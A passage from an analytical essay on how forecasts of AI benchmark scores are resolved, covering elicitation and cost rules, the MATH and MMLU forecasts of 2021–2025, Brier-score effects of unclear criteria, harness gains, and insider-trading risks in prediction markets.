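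That outcome is defensible if the forecast is about what AI can do cheaply by the deadline, but less so if it is about when a method first worked. Greenblatt dated a success by the first report of the method, even if the official submission came much later. If o3's expensive run had become affordable in 2025, that rule could be read as dating the success to December 2024, even though the option for that period had already resolved No. Criteria can avoid this by using the price on the day of the test.

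A token limit doesn't change with prices, and outsiders can check a token count more easily than a company's internal costs. Epoch AI's current protocol, set out in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, allows a model 1,000,000 tokens per problem and makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000. But a token from a large model may cost many times as much as one from a small model, so a token limit can't replace the comparison with human wages.

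### How much the resolver has to decide

AI Digest's rule left Lifland to estimate costs, interpret OpenAI's descriptions and decide which people the models were competing with. When Neyman asked what would happen if Epoch AI added harder problems to FrontierMath, Lifland said he would use the original set, and would make his best guess from public information if he couldn't get separate results. The RE-Bench question concerned seven tasks, but the final score of 1.13 covered only five. AI Digest also had to correct its OSWorld result after Epoch AI published its review.

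Lifland kept his name off the public leaderboard because he was both resolving the questions and choosing how to score the forecasts. He also published his cost calculation while people were still trading, so they could see how he would apply the rule. Traders could disagree with his figure of $1,000 for three days of a student's time, but they knew it mattered.

Cotra leaves even more to judgment. Some of her predictions allow such a large budget that nobody is likely to run the test, and in those cases she planned to rely on friends who know current AI well. When she reviewed a prediction about computer games in *Hurtling through 2026*, she thought a good general-purpose harness could probably produce a game that met her strict criteria, although nobody had published such a result. Relying on judgment may be the best way to learn what AI can do within a budget, but it would be hard to defend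 to traders who had bet the other way.

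## How the MATH and MMLU forecasts were settled, 2021 to 2025

An earlier series of forecasts, about the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, had neither the fairness condition nor the cost condition of AI Digest's survey. Its organizer, Jacob Steinhardt, published his own predictions, his reasons for them and a review of how they turned out, so readers can work out how much a different rule would have changed the results.

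### What forecasters had to predict

Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of both benchmarks, commissioned the first forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

MMLU is a 57-subject exam on which Google later compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains that MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 5,000 of them for testing. The solver must write out an answer instead of choosing one from a list, so guessing rarely helps.

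In 2021 the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the predicted pace surprisingly fast, and so did Eli Lifland, who later resolved the AI Digest survey. Lifland also entered the Hypermind contest and predicted slower progress than the crowd.

Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes Hypermind's criteria for MMLU (SOTA means "state of the art"). The question resolves to the highest score an eligible model achieves by the deadline. A model is eligible, even if unreleased, as long as it hasn't been specifically trained on MMLU data. The score must appear in a paper or an official channel of an AI company, such as its blog. A public leaderboard settles doubtful cases.

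The rule uses the best score and sets conditions on training and publication, but not on prompts, tools, cost or the number of attempts. Steinhardt summarized it for both benchmarks as the highest "credibly claimed" accuracy, subject to restrictions such as not training on the test problems.

Three other sets of forecasts covered the same ground. In December 2021 Matthew Barnett opened the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), with a deadline of January 1, 2025. In July 2022 Metaculus added *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) to match Steinhardt's questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to forecast the best scores in 2024 and 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term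 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions.

### Minerva's scores in 2022

On June 30, 2022, the day of the first deadline, Google published results for Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues made it by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022), so it counts as a new model.

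Minerva solved 33.6% of the MATH test problems with one answer each, and 50.3% with majority voting among 64 solutions per problem. Steinhardt used the higher score, which met all the conditions.

The median forecast of 12.7% was 37.6 points below the majority-voting score of 50.3% and 20.9 points below the single-answer score of 33.6%. Majority voting therefore accounts for about 44% of the miss. Forecasters would have badly underestimated progress even without voting, because they expected the best score to rise by 5.8 points and the single-answer score was 26.7 points above the previous best.

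The forecasters' predictions for later years give another way to measure the difference. The 33.6% score was already above their forecast for June 2024, and the 50.3% score was close to their forecast for June 2025. AI was therefore about two years ahead of the forecast under the rule that counts the 33.6%, and almost three years ahead under the rule that counts the 50.3%.

The Hypermind contest closed at the end of September 2021, months before the papers on chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting came out. To predict 50.3%, a forecaster would have had to expect better elicitation as well as a better model. A release-time rule wouldn't have solved this problem, because Google reported both of Minerva's scores, 33.6% and 50.3%, on the same day. Only a protocol that specified one answer per problem would have selected the lower score.

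The criteria would have permitted some stranger results too:

| Score that might have settled the June 2022 forecast | Score | Compared with the 12.7% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published score, if Minerva had come a day later | 6.9% | 5.8 points lower |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 20.9 points higher |
| Minerva, majority vote among 64 answers | 50.3% | 37.6 points higher |
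| Smaller Minerva, at least one of 256 answers correct | 84.5% | 71.8 points higher |

The last row is a pass@k score for a version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters. Hardly any resolver would have accepted it, but Hypermind's MMLU criteria, for example, do not exclude pass@k. Lewkowycz and colleagues preferred majority voting, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For problems where voting had failed and only one of the 256 answers was correct, they estimated that about 30% of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Excluding such cases, they estimated the score at over 68%, down from 84.5%.

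A cap on the number of attempts would have mattered less, unless it was very low. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that voting over 64 attempts gives 97% of the accuracy that voting over a very large number does.

The date mattered more than the elicitation method. If Google had published one day later, the record would have been 6.9% and the forecasters, who predicted 12.7%, would have been too optimistic. However, OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already public, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues ran it. A public model could therefore beat the forecast before the deadline, but the published record didn't reflect this.

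Hypermind's interface may explain a little of the miss, since it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions. But Lifland hadn't used the full width available on MATH, and he thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety's forecast for 2026 put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile.

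### Which GPT-4 score counted in 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve them. The median forecast for MATH was then 64.1% on Hypermind and 74% on Metaculus. Steinhardt expected slightly slower progress than forecasters on Metaculus did.

He resolved MATH at 69.6%, using a result from OpenAI. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, in which a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. The 69.6% came from majority voting.

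In the same experiment, OpenAI got a higher score, 78.2%, by using a second model to check the solutions. People had labeled about 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and OpenAI trained the checker to predict those labels. The checker rates each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are right, so a solution with three steps rated at 90%, 90% and 50% gets 40.5%. The system then submits the highest-rated solution.

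Steinhardt excluded the 78.2% because OpenAI had trained the checker on 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Lightman and colleagues tested it only on the other 500, so it could not have memorized labels for the problems that produced the score. I think the 78.2% is a reasonable measure of what the system could do. But the system had more training data than the benchmark's design allows, and a resolver who waived the condition would have had to guess how much that helped.

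The wording of the training condition also affected whether the 69.6% counted. OpenAI had trained the solution-writing model on correct solutions to MATH's training problems to teach it to put each step on a new line. That is acceptable if the criteria only forbid training on the test set. The MMLU criteria forbid specific training on any data from the benchmark, and the same wording for MATH would have excluded the 69.6% too. The score also has a standard error of about 2 points because it comes from only 500 problems.

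An even higher score appeared in August, after the deadline. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GPT-4 that can write and run Python programs and read their output. With one attempt per problem, it scored 69.7%. Zhou and colleagues then asked it to check each answer with more code and revise its solution if the check failed, which raised the score to 73.5%.

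Finally, they collected 16 solutions per problem and took a weighted vote. Answers that passed their check counted most, followed by answers the model couldn't check, then answers that failed. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If three solutions give 12 and all fail, 12 gets 0.6 points. If one solution gives 15 and passes, 15 gets 1 point, so the system submits 15. Weighted voting brought the score to 84.3%.

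Zhou and colleagues compared their result with a previous best of 53.9%, which other researchers had obtained from GPT-4 with better prompting and no code. They didn't count OpenAI's 69.6% or 78.2% as the previous record, perhaps because OpenAI had used only 500 of the test problems. A resolver who took the record from their comparison would have settled the June 2023 forecast almost 16 points lower than Steinhardt did.

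The choice of score also changes which platform looks better:

| GPT-4 result on MATH | Score | Hypermind (64.1%) | Metaculus (74%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved prompting, no code | 53.9% | 10.2 points too high | 20.1 points too high |
| Majority voting, counted by Steinhardt | 69.6% | 5.5 points too low | 4.4 points too high |
| Trained checker, excluded | 78.2% | 14.1 points too low | 4.2 points too low |
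| Code, checks and weighted voting, after the deadline | 84.3% | 20.2 points too low | 10.3 points too low |

In 2022 the forecasters were too pessimistic whether or not the resolver counted majority voting. In 2023 the forecasts were closer to the actual scores, so the choice of which prompting methods to count could determine whether progress was judged faster or slower than expected.

### A no-calculator condition in a comment

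Steinhardt didn't have to decide whether a model was allowed to use code, because the 84.3% result came too late. But when a reader mentioned the result under his review of the forecasts, people turned out to disagree about the rules.

Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH replied that results with calculators or scripts wouldn't count. Another participant, apparently Steinhardt, answered that he saw nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled them out. The first person then linked to a comment from early 2022 that stated this restriction, but it was under a different Metaculus question, apparently Barnett's, and he conceded that the restriction might not be part of Steinhardt's question.

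His main reason for the condition was that code makes some problems far too easy. MATH includes problems from the AIME, a contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers n from 1 to 1,000 for which n(n + 1) is divisible by 7. A student has to notice that either n or n + 1 must be a multiple of 7, and then count the cases. A short program can try all 1,000 numbers and print 285. He thought a test that allowed code would mostly measure whether a model can write a simple script.

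He also pointed out that the contests forbid calculators and that the people who took the test for comparison had not used them. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

Others were unconvinced. One commenter argued that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain a part that works like a calculator. The reply was that a human brain also computes, but everyone understands what "no calculators" means on an exam. That seems right to me, because a resolver can easily tell whether a model ran a Python program, even if the philosophical boundary between model and tool is unclear.

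Zhou and colleagues found that their version of GPT-4 scored 6.9 points higher when it could use one block of code per problem than when it could use none. It scored higher still when it could run code repeatedly and correct its mistakes.

The condition may be sensible, but forecasters who hadn't seen the comment couldn't take it into account. In July 2022, for example, Steinhardt listed giving a model a calculator among the ways that MATH scores might rise over the next year. He thought that if an AI company published a paper on mathematics, there was about a 50% chance that someone would try it. He evidently assumed that the question allowed calculators, which the comment ruled out.

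A public bet from 2022 avoided this ambiguity by stating in its terms whether calculators were allowed. Before Minerva came out, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected very rapid AI progress, and one of their milestones was a score above 90% on MATH "using a no-calculator rule".

The milestone didn't specify a prompting method. One reader predicted that no AI would pass 90% by 2030, but added that it might happen "if prompt engineering is allowed". He thought people who write elaborate prompts contribute their own common sense to the solution, so his forecast assumed a stricter rule than the one in the bet.

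The deadline solved Steinhardt's problem only for 2023. His next question concerned June 30, 2024. In 2022, his median forecast for that date had been 80.7%, and the median among the tournament's domain experts had been 80%. The 84.3% score from August 2023 exceeded both forecasts, but it counted only if code was allowed. Otherwise, the best eligible score Steinhardt had found was still 69.6%.

### MMLU and improvements that nobody published

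On MMLU, Steinhardt settled the 2023 forecast by GPT-4's 86.4%. The Metaculus median had been about 83%, and Hypermind's had been 72.5%.

Steinhardt thought GPT-4 could probably score higher on MMLU. A video overview described several ways to improve its accuracy, and people had already used better chain-of-thought prompts on other benchmarks. But no one had formally documented the gains on MMLU, so they did not affect the resolution. He had predicted that better prompting would contribute to the 2023 score, and he called this part of his forecast a near miss.

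The publication condition explains his decision. The criteria accept only papers and official company announcements, so a promising method without a published MMLU score doesn't count. To include such methods, a resolver would have had to estimate their effect, much as Lifland later estimated o3's score at human cost. Some of the gain that brought Microsoft's score to 90.1% that December may already have been achievable in June.

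Steinhardt had noticed a similar gap a year earlier. The 2022 record on MMLU was 67.5%, by DeepMind's model Chinchilla. Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, scoring 75.0% with majority voting compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. These subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a system that sent them to Minerva and everything else to Chinchilla would have scored about

67.5% + (75.0% − 54.9%) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

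Nobody had built a system combining the two models, which belonged to different parts of Google's parent company, so the record remained 67.5%. The calculation was still useful to a forecaster, because Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, less than the two models could have achieved together in July 2022.

How much an omission matters also depends on the benchmark. The missing condition on tools was a serious gap in the MATH question but a minor one in the MMLU question. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, using code raised GPT-4's MATH score by 27.5 points, from 42.2% to 69.7%. It also raised the model's score on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects from 82.7% to 86.8%, but that adds only about 1.4 points to the score for the whole exam, even if the subjects count equally.

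### The later results

Metaculus resolved Barnett's question at 94.8% on January 1, 2025, consistent with the score of about 95% that OpenAI had reported for its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The final median forecast was 95.05%, with the middle half of the distribution between 92.9% and 97.2%. Forecasters had more than three months to update after OpenAI's announcement, which makes this accuracy less impressive. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters had expected only 52% by June 2025.

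By then the elicitation rule could make little difference, because a better method could have added at most 5.2 points to o1's score. Voting alone had added 16.7 points to Minerva's. A question about when AI would pass 90% might still have depended on the rule, because GPT-4 with code had scored within 6 points of that in 2023.

The matching questions took longer to settle. Metaculus had scheduled the MMLU question to resolve on June 30, 2025, and the MATH question on August 29, but that autumn it still listed both as waiting to be resolved.

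The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored its first 38 resolved questions in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
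| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. On these four questions, both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

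A different elicitation rule might have reduced the surprise on MATH, but it probably wouldn't have removed it. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, partly because some of them hadn't considered Minerva's result. Steinhardt's figure for June 2023, which involved no calculator and excluded OpenAI's trained checker, was already almost 15 points higher.

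## Which forecasters each rule rewards and penalizes

The superforecasters scored poorly because they gave the MATH result a low probability, but their score measures only how well they predicted the event defined in the question's criteria. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually assign to that event. Any of the four resolution rules is therefore fair to everyone who reads it, as long as the question states it clearly.

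Forecasters suffer when the criteria don't specify which benchmark score to use. Readers are mistaken when they treat a forecaster's grade as a measure of something the question didn't cover, such as how well she understands AI.

### One forecaster with two honest answers

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that a new model will pass some threshold at release. If none does, she sees a 40% chance that a later method will lift an existing model over it before the deadline. Her honest forecast is 30% under the release-time rule. Under the best-score rule it is

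0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, or 58%.

The Brier score of each forecast depends on the outcome:

| Forecast | If the answer is Yes | If the answer is No |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| 58% | (0.58 − 1)² ≈ 0.18 | 0.58² ≈ 0.34 |

If only a later method passes the threshold, her penalty is 0.09 under the release-time rule and 0.18 under the best-score rule, although she honestly reported the same beliefs in both cases. Before the outcome is known, her expected penalty is 0.210 under the release-time rule and 0.244 under the best-score rule. The second is higher because her best-score forecast of 58% is closer to 50%, where the expected penalty is greatest. Someone who compares her average on release-time questions with a rival's average on best-score questions could mistake this difference for a difference in skill.

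The grade also doesn't show why a forecast was good. A second forecaster might see a 58% chance of success at release and no chance that a later method will help. Under the best-score rule, both forecasters report 58%. If a later method then succeeds, both get 0.18, although only the first thought that could happen.

### What an unclear rule costs

Now suppose the criteria ask only whether AI "will reach" the threshold, and the forecaster thinks the resolver is equally likely to count later methods or ignore them. Her honest forecast is halfway between her two answers:

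0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.44, or 44%.

This forecast gets a penalty of about 0.31 if the answer is Yes and 0.19 if it is No, for an expected penalty of 0.246. If the question had stated one of the two rules, with equal chances of either, her expected penalty would have averaged 0.227. The ambiguity therefore adds about 0.02 per question to her expected penalty, which is the square of the 14-point difference between 44% and her forecast under each rule.

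Differences in forecasting skill are also small. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of forecasts to illustrate why evaluating forecasters takes many questions. The gap reaches two standard errors only after more than 300 independent questions, and nobody has that many about benchmarks.

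Guessing which rule will apply is worse than hedging. If a forecaster assumes the release-time rule, reports 30% and is wrong about the rule, her expected penalty rises from 0.244 to 0.322. That increase is four times the increase from hedging. Even if half her guesses are right, guessing adds twice as much to her penalty on average as hedging does.

A reader who sees the 44% learns little about AI from it, because very different beliefs lead to the same number:

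| Chance of passing at release | Chance that a later method works if not | Chance that the resolver counts it | Honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| 20% | 30% | 100% | 44% |
| 44% | 0% | Any | 44% |

Ordinary resolver mistakes distort forecasts much less. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, mostly about policy, markets, courts and world affairs, and estimated an error rate of about 5%. If a resolver gave the wrong answer at random 5% of the time, the forecaster's honest forecast would move from 30% to 32%, or from 58% to about 57%. Switching between the release-time and best-score rules moves it by 28 points.

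A resolver can avoid penalizing anyone by annulling the question, but this wastes the forecasts. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled.

Question writers often notice a gap in their rules only after trading has begun. Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* was a market on whether the top language models would still fail at any such task at the end of 2024. In the comments, one participant conceded that the description was "not clear enough". Another proposed allowing up to 30 minutes of preparation for the human and 2,000 words of instructions.

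### Which knowledge pays

Some forecasters know a lot about training, and others know about elicitation or about the people who run tests and settle questions. To compare what this knowledge is worth, suppose that each of three people has the same beliefs as the forecaster in the example but learns one extra fact for certain. These are their expected penalties:

| What the person knows | Release-time rule | Best-score rule | Unclear rule |
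|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.210 | 0.244 | 0.246 |
| Whether a model will pass at release | 0 | 0.168 | 0.112 |
| Whether a later method would work | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.217 |
| How the resolver will read the criteria | 0.210 | 0.244 | 0.227 |

Knowledge of later methods doesn't help a forecaster under the release-time rule, but under the best-score rule it helps more than knowledge of training, at least with these numbers. An engineer who follows model training closely could therefore lose to someone who builds harnesses, even if the engineer makes no mistakes about training.

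A fixed protocol also favors forecasters who understand training, but they need to know the tester's habits too. For example, forecasting ARC-AGI-3 scores requires predicting which reasoning setting ARC Prize will choose and whether it will test a model before the deadline. The limited best-score rule also rewards forecasters who can estimate costs. In the AI Digest survey, traders had an advantage if they could guess how much Lifland thought a graduate student's time was worth.

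Knowing the resolver, which looks fairly unimportant in the table, becomes much more valuable once a later method has succeeded. By then everyone knows the scores, and under an unclear rule the only open question is whether they count. A forecaster with no insight into the resolver says 50% and gets 0.25, while one who knows how the resolver will decide gets 0. The 28% price in the Manifold market on GPT-4 and Claude Opus, for instance, was mostly a forecast of its creator's decision.

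Traders sometimes make such forecasts openly. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* depended on the judgment of Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers. One trader guessed from their wording that they would reject any AI trained after the contest, since its training data could include the answers. This sensible guess required no knowledge of how good AI is at mathematics.

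Forecasters who are right about AI in general can also lose under clear criteria. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved No in December 2025 because it depended on the score of the entry that won the contest's top-score prize. By the end of that month, Poetiq had reached 75% on the benchmark's public tasks with GPT-5.2. Someone who had bet on Yes because AI was about to pass 50% would have been right about AI but lost the bet, which is fair because the description stated the rule.

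### How much elicitation adds

Whether 40% is a sensible chance for a later method depends on how much elicitation can raise a score. Metaculus's tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to forecast real events, allow a fairly direct comparison. In the first quarter of 2025, 45 bots competed on 424 questions. Metaculus reports that its own template bot, which gave GPT-4o a single prompt and some news articles, finished 44th. A hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini finished 8th because it had better prompts, tools and other software.

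Metaculus' template came first when it used OpenAI's o1 instead of GPT-4o. The better model raised its rank by 43 places, more than the 36 gained through better elicitation. Ranks are a crude measure, though, and most competitors had avoided o1 because of its price, so a well-built harness around o1 might have done even better.

In 2026 Metaculus estimated that a good harness is worth about nine months of progress in models. In its fall 2025 tournament, the top five bots with elaborate harnesses beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares each forecaster with the others. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so the gain corresponds to between 6 and 12 months. A typical harness probably adds less than these five did, but a question about the best score depends only on the best attempt.

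The gain also depends on the model. Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus had a program write 100 prompts, basing new ones on the most successful, and tested the best on 230 new questions. On his scale, answering 50% every time scores 0, and the Metaculus community's forecasts score 38.8.

| Model | Standard prompt | Better of two optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
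| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

A new prompt closed 18 of the 21 points that separated the small model GPT-4.1-nano from GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the search for better prompts found none that beat the one Metaculus already used. Most of these scores have margins of error between 4 and 8 points, so only GPT-4.1-nano's improvement is clear. A forecaster who relied on small models to estimate how much prompts help would have expected too much improvement from DeepSeek-R1.

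In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing a developer would need in training to match the improvement from an elicitation technique. If a technique lets a model trained with 1 unit of computing match a plain model trained with 5 units, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

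Several of those techniques retrain the model, so they aren't elicitation, but chain-of-thought prompting is. Davidson and colleagues estimate that on many benchmarks it helps as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. A ninefold increase would take about 19 months if developers quadrupled their training compute every year. The estimates are rough because they come from results in other people's papers, often the ones that introduced the technique. Models' release scores now include much of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

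Newer measurements on coding benchmarks mostly find smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on real software problems. They also reran identical setups, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest problems, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning an identical setup changed the same share.

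On a larger set of 445 problems, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. The exceptions depended on the model. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hardest problems.

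Three sources make it possible to compare the effect of the harness with that of the model. One is a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), which collects published scores on SWE-bench. Liu and Han cite the figures from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* calculates how much of the variation in solved and failed tasks each factor explains:

| Comparison | Effect of the harness | Effect of the model |
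|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench results in the survey | 15.6 points (GPT-4o in different harnesses) | 24.2 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points across five harnesses | 16.8 points across twelve models |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 0.3% of variation | 2.7% of variation |

The middle row somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because twelve models would usually span a wider range than five harnesses even if both mattered equally. The survey also reports a narrower spread for later Claude models, 73.2% to 77.6%, but that range mixes Opus 4 with Opus 4.5.

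Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters as much as the model or more. They cite Grok 4, which scored 58.6% in a standard harness and 72–75% in its developer's own. They say an experiment that varied models and harnesses together would refute them if it found more variation between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran roughly that experiment with three models and three harnesses, and the model explained nine times as much of the variation as the harness. This counts against their thesis for ordinary coding harnesses, although three models are too few to settle it.

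However, a determined person can gain far more on an unusual benchmark than the small average difference between finished products suggests. When the best language models alone scored 18% on the original ARC puzzles, the method in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reached 53.6%. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 99.0%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also finds that a new harness may change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score.

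For a coding benchmark in late 2026, a 40% chance that a later prompting method will raise an old model's score past the threshold makes sense if the best score at release is a few points short, but probably not if it is 20 points short. For unfamiliar games or puzzles, a 20-point gap would not rule out such an increase.

### Traders who can build the method

Honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasters can't affect the outcome. Under the best-score rule, some forecasters can affect it by publishing a method that pushes a model over the threshold. A forecaster who finds such a method but gave a probability below 50% gets a better score if the method stays hidden. If she gave 30%, for example, her Brier score is 0.49 if she publishes and 0.09 if she keeps quiet and nobody else finds the method. If she gave 58%, publishing improves her score from 0.34 to 0.18.

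In a betting market, holders of Yes shares can pay to search for a prompting method that raises the old model's score. Greenblatt's work on ARC-AGI used about $40,000 worth of GPT-4o. A trader who could raise the chance of a Yes by 50 percentage points would need 80,000 shares, each paying $1 if the market resolves Yes, to cover that cost. Few benchmark markets are big enough for that, but a trader testing a cheap prompt would need a much smaller stake.

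Some markets invite traders to do this. Manifold's *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well* was about a text game in which the player collects treasures from a cave. It would resolve Yes if anyone posted, by the end of 2024, a prompting method that got a GPT model to bring back five treasures. Traders put the chance at 49%. The creator promised not to bet, but any trader could have tried to write the winning prompt.

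Traders who want to win have a reason to search for better prompting methods. When one succeeds, everyone can see the result and learn more about the model, much as they did from Taelin's $10,000 prize. But the market price then partly reflects how hard traders are expected to search.

A rule that accepts any method within the question's wording risks counting one that doesn't show the ability the creator wanted to test. The Colossal Cave rules banned outside tools and hints about the current state of the game, but they allowed introductory material of unspecified length. A trader might have put a complete route through the cave in that material, and the model would then have collected the treasures by following directions.

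Another Manifold market, on whether a language model could solve a puzzle with interlocking pieces, limited how much of their own solution traders could put in the prompt. The prompt had to be public, replicable and shorter than 300 words, and it could not list the shape of every piece or give step-by-step coding instructions.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* was about a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 30 wins. The market's creator planned to play 20 games against GPT-5 with a fixed prompt, so traders could not influence the result and profit by writing a better one. GPT-5 had to avoid handing over an instant win in at least 18 of the games. Luck still mattered, because a model that avoids such mistakes in 85% of games would reach 18 out of 20 about 40% of the time.

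### Employees who know the score early

The release-time rule gives an advantage to some employees of the model's developer, because they see the release score before the public does. A fixed protocol may give the same advantage to the tester's staff, and the best-score rule gives it to anyone with an unpublished prompting method that raises the score.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, many of them bets on the release dates of OpenAI's products. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. This pattern suggests insider trading but doesn't prove it.

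In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer over Polymarket trades that made about $1.2 million. The trades were bets on what people were searching for on Google (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). Google said he had found confidential marketing material with a tool available to all employees (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). He has asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

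None of these cases involved a benchmark score, but a score is as easy to trade on as a release date, and many employees may see it before the announcement.

Inside information can make a price more accurate only if other traders recognize it or the insider bets enough to move the price. In early 2023 people suspected that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was running on GPT-4. It was, and some people at Microsoft and OpenAI must have known, yet *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* reports that the market on this question stayed at 50–60%. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a market on whether a major public statement about AI would appear within days. Traders who had no evidence that one was coming quickly pushed the price down to 10%. On the first day only one person was buying Yes, and the others knew him mainly as an active user of the site,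 so they didn't assume he had inside information.

Honest forecasters pay for the insider's advantage in a betting market, where one side's profit is the other side's loss. A plain Brier score protects them, because it doesn't depend on what anyone else predicted. Metaculus' relative scores do not. In its head-to-head comparison, a forecaster who gives 58% to an event that happens, against an insider's 99%, gets

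100 × ln(0.58 / 0.99) ≈ −53.

If this happens often, good forecasters may stop entering such questions, and the prices would then no longer reflect what they know. Platforms can reduce the problem by closing a question before the developer is likely to have tested the model.

### Developers who choose what to publish

Developers can influence a forecast without betting on it, because they choose the harness, the settings and which scores to announce. They also have much stronger reasons to want a high score than winning a bet. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that the developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points above the best results from open-source harnesses, and attributes the difference to the harness.

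Forecasters who know that developers choose favorable harnesses can allow for it. If a developer usually gains 3 points this way, reaching 70% on its announced score is about as hard as reaching 67% in an outside test, so the forecast probability of reaching 70% should be higher under the release-time rule than for an outside test. This is fair to forecasters, but it can mislead a reader who treats the result as a neutral measurement. Under the best-score rule, choosing the most favorable harness does not distort the result.

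Hiding a strong result does more harm under that rule. A company may keep a score secret because it doesn't plan to release the model or doesn't want competitors to know how good it is. The question then resolves No even though the model has the ability, which rewards forecasters who predicted the company wouldn't publish the score.

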